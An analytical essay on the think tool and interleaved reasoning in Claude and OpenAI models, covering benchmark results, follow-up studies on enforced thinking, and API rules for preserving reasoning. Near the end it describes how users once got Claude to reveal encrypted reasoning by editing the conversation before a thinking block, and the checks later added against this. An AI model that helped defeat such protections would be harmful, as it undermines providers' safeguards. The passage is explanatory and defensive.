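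In the first example, a user wants to cancel a flight. The example lists the user ID, reservation ID and reason as facts to collect. It then goes through the cancellation rules, checking whether the user booked within the last 24 hours, what the ticket class and insurance are if not, and whether the user has already flown any part of the trip. It ends with a plan to collect what is missing, verify the rules and get confirmation. An agent that followed this example would do well on the economy booking above, because the example contains nearly the whole decision procedure.

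The second example is a booking for three people with two checked bags each. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership level. For a regular member booking economy, each passenger gets one free bag and the other three bags cost $150 in total. For a silver or gold member, all the bags are free. The example also includes the payment rules, which allow at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards, all of which must already be in the customer's profile.

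So the prompt does at least three things. It makes Claude call the tool more often, or at least asks it to. It shows Claude what a useful thought looks like. It also repeats specific airline rules and demonstrates how to apply them. Anthropic attributes the gain to the second of these, suggesting that Claude benefited from examples of how to think because the airline policy is complex. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, as becomes clear when the $k = 1$ scores are arranged by prompt:

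| Airline, k = 1 | Standard prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.332 | Not reported |
| Extended thinking | 0.412 | Not reported |
| Think tool | 0.404 | 0.584 |

Adding the tool raised the score by 7.2 points, and adding the prompt raised it by another 18. If the same checklist and examples would also have added 18 points to the baseline, the tool itself accounts for only about 7 points. If Claude can use the checklist only when it has somewhere to write out the answers, the tool contributed to the full 25-point gain. Both explanations are plausible. Anthropic could not have given the baseline agent the exact prompt, which refers to the think tool, but it could have asked that agent to make the same checks before acting. Adding these instructions to the extended thinking agent would have been an even more natural test, because that agent already had a place to reason.

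The missing comparisons matter most for the article's claim that the think tool with the optimised prompt did "significantly better" than extended thinking. It scored 17 points higher, but only the think-tool agent had airline-specific guidance, and with equal prompts the two methods were level. The 17-point gap is good evidence that developers should write domain-specific instructions, but not that a think tool is better than native thinking.

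Anthropic also does not say how it developed the prompt. If it adjusted the wording after looking at failures on the same 50 tasks, the 0.584 partly measures how well the prompt fits those tasks, and a new set of airline requests would give a lower score. There is no evidence that either example copies a test task, but this has happened with the same benchmark. In December 2025, the HAL team at Princeton removed all of one agent program's results from its leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the program's worked examples contained tasks from the test.

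### How stable is the baseline?

The same leaderboard's independent scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all higher than Anthropic's airline baseline. *Claude-3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)* lists scores of 44% with a program made for τ-bench and 56% with a general-purpose one. With a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens, the model scored 44% and 52%, respectively. Each score comes from a single run of the 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points between them means little.

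Even so, changing the agent program apparently moved the score by 12 points, more than the think tool did on its own. The 56% is almost as high as Anthropic's result with the optimised prompt. The comparison with the 33.2% baseline is not exact, because Anthropic left out the think tool that τ-bench normally supplies. If the HAL team kept the standard tools, its 44% is closer to a test of the unprompted think tool, for which Anthropic reported 40.4%. In retail, *TAU-bench Retail* gives Claude 72.2% in a single run, below all three of Anthropic's scores. A developer using a different program may therefore start from a different baseline and gain a different number of points from the tool.

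### The SWE-bench result

The programming test is a simpler comparison between runs with the think tool and runs without it. Anthropic reports that the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with it and 144 without. Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that their scores are equally spread out, gave $t(38.89) = 6.71$ with $p < 0.001$, so a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance if the tool had no effect.

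The article does not define a sample, but it is probably one run through the whole benchmark rather than one attempt at one problem. Single attempts either pass or fail, so their scores vary far too much for 30 of them to reveal a difference of 1.6 points.

The reported effect size was $d = 1.47$. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. If the 1.6% improvement means percentage points, the spread here was about $1.6 / 1.47 \approx 1.1$ points. Scores averaged over hundreds of problems vary little from run to run, so even a small improvement can produce a large $d$. The effect size therefore shows that the improvement was easy to detect, not that it was big. According to Data Phoenix, Anthropic used 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its launch scores. On that set, 1.6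 points would be about eight problems.

Anthropic says the think tool contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 62.3%, then the state of the art. Anthropic estimates that the model would have scored about 60.7% without the tool, so most of the performance came from the model and its other tools.

The statistical evidence for this gain is much stronger than for the gain from the unprompted tool on τ-bench, because there were so many runs. But the test has a smaller version of the prompt problem, because the SWE-bench definition advises the agent to consider several fixes and choose a simple one. That advice might help an agent even without a tool to write in. The test also doesn't compare the tool with extended thinking. Repeating it on SWE-bench Verified with the best current models would not be very informative, because they have little room to improve. Claude Opus 5 is in first place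 at 97% on Vals AI's archived leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Anthropic's advice to developers

From these results, Anthropic identified three situations in which Claude benefits most from the think tool:

- Claude has to analyse the output of earlier tool calls carefully before acting, and may have to change its approach.
- Claude has to follow detailed policies and check that it complies with them.
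- Claude makes a series of decisions that build on each other, and mistakes are costly.

Anthropic found no improvement from the think tool on tasks that need only a single tool call, or several calls that Claude can make in parallel. It also found none on tasks with few constraints, where Claude's default behaviour is already good enough. In both cases, the tool still makes the prompt longer and may add output tokens. Anthropic recommended extended thinking for these simpler tasks, and for coding, mathematics and physics problems that need no tools.

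Anthropic gives no measurements for the two situations where it doesn't expect the tool to help. There is more support for the three where it does, since an airline conversation usually involves all of them. But because they occur together, the experiment cannot show which of them made the tool useful.

Anthropic's main recommendation for implementing the think tool is to write instructions with examples from the developer's own domain. The instructions should show how detailed the reasoning should be, how to break complex instructions into steps, how to decide common cases and how to check for missing information. Anthropic reports that long instructions worked better in the *system prompt*, the developer's general instructions at the start of the context, than in the tool's description. It gives no figures for this, but placing them there is easy to try. Anthropic also suggests starting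 with cases in which the agent currently fails, then reading the thoughts it writes and adjusting the prompt.

In a note later added to the top of the article, Anthropic recommends extended thinking instead of a dedicated think tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved since its release.

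## Does the think tool help other models?

Other models do not reliably show the gains that Anthropic measured with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made agents call a think tool before every step. Most of the agents served customers less well as a result, though many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. An optional think tool did help another model, DeepSeek V3.2, write programs that solve puzzles. The results probably depend on what the agent thinks about and whether it would have reasoned without the tool.

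### Making the tool compulsory

In *enforced thinking*, the agent must call the think tool before each tool call and each reply, rather than when it chooses. Li and colleagues instructed the agent to "think about your next step" before doing anything else, and told it that this had the highest priority. The instruction included no examples from the agent's domain. They compared these agents with agents that called the ordinary tools directly.

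The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tests six models with the think tool on the two domains of τ-bench and on 224 phone-assistant tasks from the ToolSandbox benchmark, such as setting a reminder. The phone score measures how closely the agent's actions match a list of expected milestones, so it is not a success rate. Each cell gives the score without the think tool, then the score with enforced thinking.

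| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.22 → 73.21 | 50.00 → 42.00 | 67.27 → 61.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.03 → 68.14 | 58.00 → 52.00 | 69.24 → 68.85 |
| GPT-4o | 64.04 → 57.89 | 44.00 → 42.00 | 66.47 → 66.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.83 → 37.43 | 58.00 → 20.00 | 48.04 → 28.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.04 → 66.35 | 54.17 → 58.00 | 69.44 → 69.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.00 → 53.91 | 34.00 → 18.00 | 67.94 → 67.39 |

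(The paper states a drop of 37 points for Gemini in retail and 14 for gpt-oss-120b in airline. Neither matches the scores.)

Seventeen of the 18 scores fell. Gemini's losses were very large, but four of the six phone-assistant scores changed by less than a point. The airline scores look like single runs of the 50 tasks, so GPT-4o's two-point loss there would be a difference of one conversation.

Li and colleagues later revised the paper under the title *Thinking Is Not Telling*. They tested five models in three customer-service settings, running every task three times with different random seeds. Enforced thinking now lowered pass^1 in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and setting and raised it in 5. GPT-5's pass^1 in the retail setting fell from 74.78% to 69.57%, or 18 fewer successes in 345 conversations. GPT-4.1's pass^1 in the airline setting rose from 44.00% to 52.00%, or 12 more successes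 in 150 conversations.

In the first version, GPT-4.1 scored six points lower in airline with enforced thinking (52) than without the tool (58). In the second version, its score with enforced thinking is still 52, but its score without the tool is 44, so the six-point loss became an eight-point gain. The team may have changed more than the number of runs. Still, most of the effects are smaller than the 14-point change in this baseline, so it is a poor reference for measuring them.

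The revised count is also only weak evidence that enforced thinking does harm. If enforced thinking made no difference and each combination were equally likely to go up or down, at least 10 of the 15 would still fall about 15% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because it treats the combinations as independent when they share models and tasks. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that enforced thinking helps customer-service agents in general, but less reason to think that it usually harms them.

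Mistakes by the simulated customers add to the uncertainty. *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, a 2025 paper on redesigning an agent's tools, describes and corrects errors and ambiguities in some of τ-bench's retail scripts. It then has the simulated customer recall its instructions before each reply, which raised the success rate of an agent using Llama 3.1 405B by 1.8% with no change to the agent. GPT-5's two-point retail loss in the table above is about that size, and GPT-4.1's is smaller.

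### The garden-hose order

Li and colleagues think that enforced thinking does harm because it makes agents tell customers less. An agent may work out privately that a rule limits what the customer can have, then leave the rule out of its reply. The customer then chooses without knowing about the rule, and the agent carries out the wrong request.

In the main example, a retail customer wants to return five items and cancel a garden hose she has just ordered. The hose is part of a larger order, and the shop can cancel only whole orders. She is scripted to drop the cancellation if she can't cancel the hose alone, so the right outcome is to return the five items and cancel nothing.

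The agent without a think tool warned her that it would have to cancel the whole order. She decided to keep the order, and the agent completed the task correctly. The agent with enforced thinking first wrote a thought about confirming the details, the refund method and the reason for cancelling. It then listed the hose among her requests and asked her to confirm. She said yes, and the task failed.

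This example does not quite fit the title *Thinking Is Not Telling*, because the printed thought never mentions the rule, so the agent had no conclusion about it to pass on. Li and colleagues wrote in the paper's first version that the agent's reasoning had overlooked the rule. The instruction to think about the next step seems to have led the agent to plan a confirmation message without checking the rules.

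A failed airline conversation has the same ambiguity. The customer wanted a nonstop outbound flight and had forgotten that his return flight was already nonstop. Both agents had his booking in their context. The agent with enforced thinking didn't mention it and offered him a choice of nonstop flights in each direction, so he picked a new return flight that he didn't need. The other agent began by reading out his current booking and saying that the return would stay the same.

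The phone-assistant example shows a problem with the test more than with the agent. The simulated user wants to know how many days are left until Christmas, but is told not to reveal this and opens by asking when Christmas is. The agent with enforced thinking answered "December 25, 2025", and the user thanked it and left, which counts as a failure. The other agent mentioned that the Wi-Fi was off and offered to turn it on, which prompted the user to ask for the number of days. A talkative agent has an advantage when simulated users reveal what they want only if the conversation continues. Real customers sometimes behave this way, but they can usually ask a follow-up question without encouragement.

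### Do quieter agents fail more?

Li and colleagues tested the explanation on more than a few conversations by counting replies of at least 150 tokens. With enforced thinking, the average number of these replies per conversation fell from 1.24 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.64 to 0.12 for GPT-4o.

However, the models with shorter replies were not always the ones that did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell far more than any other model's, yet its long replies fell only from 0.42 to 0.34, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5's long replies fell only from 3.09 to 3.04, but it lost eight points in airline. GPT-4.1 cut its long replies by almost two thirds but lost less than a point in retail.

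Because length is only a rough measure of what an agent tells the customer, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 split each reply into separate statements and count those that gave the customer information. With enforced thinking, the count fell for nearly every model. A human expert checked 20 of DeepSeek-V3.1's conversations, half of them with enforced thinking, and found that the average fell from 47.1 statements to 37.8, or about 20%. GPT-4.1's average for the same conversations fell from 47.8 to 32.5, or 32%, so the automatic counts may exaggerate the effect.

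Neither count shows that the missing information caused the failures. An agent that has misunderstood a task may also say less about it.

### Putting information back into failed conversations

In the revised paper, Li and colleagues tested this more directly. They took failed conversations, edited a reply the agent gave before its first change to the database, and checked whether that change then came out right. If the agent failed because it hadn't told the customer something, adding the missing fact to the reply should let the customer correct the agent.

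One of the edited conversations again involves a garden hose. The customer wants to return the hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots, all from the same order. As in the water-bottle task described earlier, the shop allows either a return or an exchange, so the agent cannot do both. In the failed run, the agent listed both requests and asked for confirmation. The experiment had four conditions:

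- **Missing information.** The edited reply included a fact that the agent had disclosed in a successful run of the same task. Here it said that the agent could not process a return and an exchange for the same order.
- **The failed agent's own thought.** The reply included details from the thought that the agent had already written. In this case, they were the order number and the fact that the new boots were available.
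- **Verbosity.** The reply became much longer and more polite but contained no new facts.
- **Reasoning from a successful run.** The addition came from the reasoning of an agent that had completed the task.

Extra politeness corrected the first database change in 6.08% of cases. Reasoning from a successful run corrected it in 16.35%, the highest rate of the four conditions. The politeness condition is a useful control because some failed conversations would go better on a second attempt even without any important change. The difference of about ten percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of useful content than the full 16.35%.

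So useful content changed what some agents did, and longer replies alone could not explain this. But even with the best addition, more than 80% of the first database changes were wrong. The effect on final success was even weaker, which is unsurprising because a retail task can require several database changes, and an agent that gets the first one right can still make a mistake later.

The hiking-boots example also suggests why the failed agent's own thought had limited use. In it, the agent noted that the hose, the backpack and the boots were all in one order, which is the fact that makes the rule apply, but did not mention the rule. Sharing the whole thought with the customer would not have told her that she had to choose. Some failures that look like poor communication are failures of reasoning, which would help explain why good reasoning from another run worked best.

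GPT-4.1 also identified the missing information, so the test depends on its judgement. Li and colleagues ran the labelling twice and found it was more consistent when the model had to point to evidence. For statements about constraints, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. This shows the labels were repeatable, but the model could have made the same mistakes both times.

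### Telling the agent to speak up

If an agent leaves out useful facts, a developer can instruct it to share them. Li and colleagues added an instruction to interact actively with the user and disclose as much as possible about the database and any changes the agent might make to it. With enforced thinking and this instruction, GPT-4o's airline score rose from 35.33 to 48.00. That is 19 more successes in 150 conversations, a little over two standard errors if we treat the conversations as independent.

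The first version of the paper tested the same kind of instruction on agents without a think tool. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the instruction raised retail scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points and airline scores by 0 to 4. It raised GPT-4o's airline score by only two points, compared with nearly 13 when the model had to think. This fits the idea that enforced thinking suppressed something that the instruction restored, although the two figures come from different sets of runs.

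The repaired agent was not clearly better than one without a think tool. On airline tasks, GPT-4o scored 44% without the tool in the first version and 46% with the disclosure instruction. The instruction may have removed most of the harm from compulsory thinking without making the thinking worthwhile.

A developer can also put this advice in the think tool's description. Li and colleagues wrote a version that tells the agent to think about what the user needs to know to make an informed decision, while the original instruction mentions only the agent's next step.

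### Twenty chances to eat a marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) compared compulsory and optional deliberation in a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could say "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run with one marshmallow, and waiting to the end earned two.

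The agents could also use a tool, `raise_a_question`, to question their own decision up to three times per step. Using it did not change the environment. Bogdanov and colleagues told agents in half of the conditions that they *must* use tools to validate their decisions, and in the other half that they *may*. The researchers also varied each agent's assigned age, how much it liked marshmallows and whether it could see what other agents did. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

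About 17% of the agents ate early. The team estimated how each condition changed the odds that an agent who hadn't yet eaten would eat at a given step. Compulsory questioning raised those odds by 10% (odds ratio 1.10). If 17 in 100 agents would otherwise eat early, raising the odds by 10% at every step would increase that number to about 18 or 19.

The *p*-value was below 0.001, but with so many runs even a very small difference can reach that level. Some agents could also see one another's choices, so not all the runs were independent. Other parts of the prompt had much larger effects. Compared with an adult persona, the odds ratio was 8.65 for a child persona and 5.60 for a senior persona. Telling the agent that it felt neutral about marshmallows instead of craving them cut the odds by about three quarters.

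Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that compulsory questioning drew the agents' attention to the temptation. Among the agents that ate, those required to use the tool were more likely to justify eating by weighing costs and benefits (36.1% against 32.6%) and less likely to justify it by impulse or craving (35.6% against 39.4%). The team treats these explanations as text the agents produced and does not claim that they show why the agents acted.

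The task is too artificial to show much about how a think tool would affect a working agent. The best choice is the same at all 20 steps, and the agent knows the rules from the start. It has no new records to interpret or policies to check, which is when a think tool should be most useful. The agents also wrote ordinary thoughts in both conditions, so the experiment compared more deliberation with less. At most, it shows that making an agent reconsider a settled decision can occasionally lead it to abandon the right choice. Bogdanov and colleagues also warn that their setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

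### Writing programs and choosing tools

Some of the clearest evidence for a think tool outside Claude comes from grid puzzles rather than customer service. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

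Their program first ran five agents to look for patterns. Other agents read these findings, wrote Python code for the rule and tested it on the example pairs. Both kinds of agent had an optional think tool, and the model's native thinking was off throughout. The program could submit two answers per puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if either was right.

With the think tool, this set-up solved 57.50% of the puzzles. When Moghe and Chin took the tool away from the code-writing agents, the share solved fell to 51.75%, a drop of 23 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.50 to 9.00 percentage points. Preventing the agents from revising their code after a failed test lowered the share solved by only 0.75 points, which was within the noise.

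Removing the tool also made each puzzle 32% cheaper, so the agents were doing much less work without it. Moghe and Chin acknowledge they cannot tell whether the tool helped by giving the model a separate place to think or just by making it write more reasoning. They also chose the full set-up after seeing its scores on the same 400 puzzles, which may have made the loss from removing the tool look slightly larger. They repeated their main comparisons on a Qwen model but did not test removing the think tool there, so this is evidence about one model.

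The 1.6% gain that Anthropic reported on SWE-bench is still the coding result closest to ordinary software work. It is in the same direction as the puzzle result, and in both tasks the agent can run code and learn from the output.

Thinking before every action may also fail to help agents that don't deal with customers. *ToolSearcher* (2026) presents a model trained to search a large collection of tools for the ones a request needs. A variant that wrote a plan before every search, both in training and in use, did not consistently choose better tools. Turning on native thinking in general-purpose models did not improve their overall results either. The paper suggests that extra reasoning can broaden a search until it drifts away from the function the user needs. These experiments did not use a think tool, but they are another reason to doubt that more thinking always helps.

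### Why did Claude benefit?

The most obvious difference between the two customer-service experiments is whether thinking was compulsory. With the standard prompt, Claude could choose when to think, and its airline score rose by 7.2 points. Agents in the enforced-thinking study had to write a thought even before greeting a customer or asking for a user ID.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because frequent thinking does not always hurt performance. Anthropic's optimised airline prompt also asked Claude to think before most of the important steps, and Claude's score rose by another 18 points.

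The prompts also differed in what they told the agents to think about. Claude's optimised prompt had airline-specific checks and examples, while the enforced-thinking instruction covered only the next step. When Li and colleagues classified a sample of the agents' thoughts, more than half of those from the GPT models were plans for further action. An agent can sensibly plan to ask for confirmation and still miss the rule that makes the request impossible. This difference in prompts is probably the best explanation for the gap between the two airline results, although nobody has shown that the airline examples would improve GPT-5's or GPT-4o's results.

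Some models may also have trouble with the compulsory tool call itself. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment in which agents wrote a thought as ordinary text before each action, as in ReAct. Across seven models and the two τ-bench domains, scores rose in 7 of 14 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had lost 38 points in the airline domain with the compulsory tool, scored 60% both with and without a written thought. GPT-5 gained about two points in each domain.

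The paper says this second experiment shows a similar trend, but the numbers look quite different. If thinking itself had caused Gemini's 38-point drop, written thoughts should have lowered its score somewhat too. A problem with calling the tool is a more plausible cause, as o1's scores on SWE-bench had also depended heavily on the format of its tool calls. Written thoughts did hurt Qwen3-30B-A3B in retail, where its score fell from 54.39% to 22.61%, although it gained six points in airline.

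Native reasoning may explain part of the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the think tool with extended thinking turned off, and DeepSeek V3.2 with native thinking off, so the tool gave both models a place to reason that they otherwise lacked. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are native reasoning models, so a compulsory thought may mostly have repeated reasoning they had already done. GPT-4o does not fit this pattern, because it has no native thinking and still lost six points in retail.

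Separating these explanations would require testing one model on the same tasks while varying whether the tool is absent, optional or compulsory, whether the instructions are general or domain-specific, and whether native thinking is on or off. Anthropic and Li et al. each tested only a few of these combinations, and they used different models.

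## How does interleaved thinking work in Claude and in OpenAI's models?

Current Claude and OpenAI models can resume their native thinking after each tool result, without a think tool. The agent loop stays the same, except that the developer's program must also return the model's earlier reasoning with each tool result. Both companies have changed the rules for this since 2025. Newer models keep their reasoning for longer, but the newest ones may reject or drop it if the developer edits the conversation before it.

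### One request to Claude

In the London example above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made two lookups after a single thinking block. In the current version, Albert runs a similar request on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which interleaves thinking with tool calls. The user is organising an outdoor technology meetup in London for the next evening, and asks whether to move it indoors and what to open the talk with.

The program sends this request with the definitions of a weather tool and a news tool. Claude's response contains four blocks, in this order:

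1. A thinking block, which notes that the two lookups are unrelated, so Claude can make both at once.
2. A short text telling the user what Claude will check.
3. A call to the weather tool for London.
4. A call to the news tool for "outdoor tech".

The response has the stop reason "tool_use", which means Claude is waiting for tool results. The program runs both tools. One returns 62°F and cloudy skies, and the other returns three general technology headlines. The program then adds Claude's entire response, unchanged, to the conversation as one message and the tool results as another, and calls Claude again.

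Claude begins its second response with a new thinking block, where it notes that the weather tool returned current conditions rather than a forecast for the next evening, and decides to say so. It then writes its recommendation, including the warning.

Claude does not think at every step. Albert set the effort level to "xhigh", the second highest, because at lower levels Claude may not think at all on such small examples. He adds that when asked only about the weather in Paris, Claude usually calls a tool without thinking first.

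### Why thinking blocks carry a signature

Anthropic's interface is *stateless*, meaning it does not store the conversation between requests. The developer's program stores everything, including Claude's thinking, and sends it back with each request. Without a safeguard, the program could change Claude's thoughts or invent new ones, and Claude would continue from them as if they were its own. Each thinking block therefore has a *signature*. An early version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, written for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes the signature as a cryptographic token that verifies that Claude generated the block.

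The signature now also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*. The readable text beside it is a summary written by another model, and on recent models that text is empty unless the developer asks for it. When the program returns the block, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning back into Claude's context. If the program writes its own text into an empty thinking field, the server ignores that text.

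Some reasoning arrives in `redacted_thinking` blocks, whose content Anthropic has hidden for safety reasons. The program has to return these too, but a program that keeps only blocks labelled `thinking` will lose them.

It has become easier to leave out thinking blocks by accident. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interface rejected a tool result returned without its thinking block. Anthropic's documentation still requires developers to return the blocks within a turn, but Albert writes that the interface accepts a Sonnet 5.5 request without them. Claude then continues without the reasoning that led to the tool call. In the meetup example this would hardly matter, because the first thought contained nothing that Claude needed later. But if Claude had ruled out several causes in its early thoughts during a long debugging task, it would have to rule them out again.

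### From the beta header to adaptive thinking

When interleaved thinking first became available, in the Claude 4 models, developers had to turn it on by adding the *beta header* `interleaved-thinking-2025-05-14`, a line in the request that enables a feature Anthropic is still testing. Developers also set a thinking budget, as they had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but with interleaving the budget covered all the thinking blocks in a turn, so it could exceed the length limit for a single response.

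With a fixed budget, Claude thinks on every request. Anthropic has since replaced this with *adaptive thinking*, in which Claude decides whether to think on each request and for how long. The developer chooses an effort level instead of a token budget. Adaptive thinking interleaves automatically, without a header. The table combines the current rules with those in the current version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

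| Claude model | How a developer gets interleaved thinking |
|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | Not available |
| Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models | Fixed budget with the beta header |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not available |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Adaptive thinking, which the developer has to turn on. The header still works with a fixed budget, but Anthropic advises against it |
| Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | Adaptive thinking, which the developer has to turn on |
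| Claude 5 and later | Adaptive thinking, on by default |

The interface accepts the header on every model and ignores it where it has no effect. Opus 4.6 still accepts a fixed budget, but it interleaves only in adaptive mode. If a developer moves an agent from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and keeps the old settings, the agent therefore goes back to thinking once per turn, without an error message.

Claude uses a single thinking mode for each turn. If a program turns thinking on or off between a tool call and its result, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. Anthropic advises developers to change the setting only between turns, and to look for thinking blocks in the response if they want to confirm that thinking was active.

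A thinking block between two tool calls may contain a progress update rather than reasoning. Several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, can write a short update before a tool call to tell the user what they have found and what they will do next, and each update arrives as its own thinking block. When summaries are turned on, a developer cannot tell these blocks from reasoning, so counting thinking blocks in an agent's logs can overstate how often it reasoned.

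### How o3 and o4-mini reason between calls

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from 2025, also think between tool calls. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models* describes both as trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* says they were also trained to use tools within this reasoning, which OpenAI calls the *chain of thought*. During training, the reasoning stayed in context between tool calls within a turn, so a program that discards it after each call runs the model under conditions unlike those it was trained in.

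One of OpenAI's examples shows how often these models can reason in a single turn. The user asked for the internal database IDs of cities that hosted the Olympics in the past 20 years, and for the cities with recent Olympic news. o4-mini, running at low effort, made 18 function calls one after another, nine to look up IDs and nine to search the web. It reasoned before every call and again before the answer.

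The developer could read a summary of only one of these 19 pieces of reasoning, probably because the others were too short for OpenAI's system to summarise. In that piece, which came just after the search for news about Vancouver, o4-mini noted that the Invictus Games are not part of the Olympics and should be left out. The search had presumably returned a story about those games. There would have been no particular reason to mention them in a plan written at the start of the turn.

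OpenAI advises developers not to ask the models for more planning before each tool call, because they already reason between calls. It warns that asking for more may make performance worse. OpenAI gives no measurements for this, but the enforced-thinking results for GPT-5, a later OpenAI reasoning model, weakly support it.

### Three ways to keep a reasoning item

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives a simpler example, in which a user asks o4-mini about today's weather in Paris. The response contains a *reasoning item* and a function call with the city's latitude and longitude. The reasoning item has an ID but no readable reasoning. The program runs the function, adds the temperature to the conversation and calls the model again with the reasoning item still in place. The model then answers that it is 16.3°C. OpenAI counts the two requests as a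 single turn.

A reasoning item does the same job as Claude's thinking block. There are three ways to return one:

- The program sends the new function result with `previous_response_id`, the ID of the last response. OpenAI has stored the earlier conversation, including the reasoning, and puts it back into the model's context.
- The program keeps the conversation itself and adds all the items from each response to the next input. OpenAI still stores the reasoning, so the item's ID is enough for it to find the text.
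- The program returns an item that carries the reasoning in encrypted form, in a field called `encrypted_content`. This is for organisations that have an agreement with OpenAI to keep none of their data, and for any developer who turns storage off. OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it to generate the next response and discards it without writing it to disk.

The encrypted version works much like Claude's signature, except that Anthropic uses its method for every developer. In 2025, developers using OpenAI's models had to ask for the encrypted content in each request, but OpenAI now includes it by default whenever it isn't storing the response.

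All three methods use OpenAI's Responses interface. The older Chat Completions interface cannot carry o3's or o4-mini's reasoning from one function call to the next, so an agent that uses it loses its earlier reasoning at each step. This matters when interpreting benchmark results, because the same model may have kept its reasoning in one study and lost it in another. OpenAI reports a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench from keeping it. GPT-6.2, one of OpenAI's newest models, can call tools only through the Responses interface, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*.

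### What stays after the turn ends

In 2025, OpenAI's interface removed a turn's reasoning once the user sent a new message, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. OpenAI explained that it had trained its models to give their best answers without reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described the same rule in its 2026 version, written for GPT-5.5. Developers had to return everything since the last user message unchanged, and OpenAI discarded older reasoning.

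Newer models keep more. The table gives the default behaviour when the program returns all the reasoning it has received.

| Models | Reasoning from the current turn | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Stays | Removed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Stays | Stays |
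| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Stays | Removed |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | Stays | Stays |

Developers can change these defaults. Anthropic lets them clear old thinking blocks or keep them longer. OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting accepts `current_turn` and `all_turns`, though not every model supports `all_turns`. The model's response includes the value that was used.

In the cancelled-flight example, a newer model can therefore still read its native thinking about the booking when the customer sends another message. This used to be an advantage of the think tool.

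Reasoning may still disappear if the developer switches models, because only certain models can read each other's reasoning blocks. On Anthropic's platform, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves from Opus 5.5 up to Fable 5.1 but loses it when it moves in the other direction. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

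Some *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, follow a similar protocol. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the model's reasoning during a series of tool calls and drop it after the final message. MiniMax also trained its M2 models to think between calls with their earlier reasoning in the context. Developers who run such a model themselves have to apply these rules in their own code, since no company's server does it for them.

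### What happens when a developer edits the conversation

*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Written reasoning is especially useful for this, which is one reason companies encrypt it. But encryption alone didn't prevent distillation. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could change the conversation before an encrypted thinking block, send the block back, and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

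Anthropic's newest models therefore check that everything before a thinking block is unchanged since Claude wrote the block. This includes the system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. If something has changed, the interface returns an error, unless the developer has set it to drop the affected blocks and continue.

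OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, also as a safeguard against distillation. Its interface removes a reasoning item if "you insert or edit content before the reasoning item", for example by rewriting an earlier tool result. Developers can still add new items after the reasoning, or delete whole items if they leave the rest unedited. Even when the interface removes reasoning, the request goes through, and the response can list what was removed and why.

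The list can also contain four other reasons for removal:

- The label that identifies the end user, called `safety_identifier`, differs between the request that created the item and the one that reuses it. Supplying the label on only one of the two requests counts as a difference. Like the rule on edits, this starts with GPT-6.2.
- The conversation has moved to another model family or a less capable model.
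- The item comes from another organisation, or from a different workspace under a different user.
- The item belongs to an earlier turn, and the model is using reasoning only from the current one.

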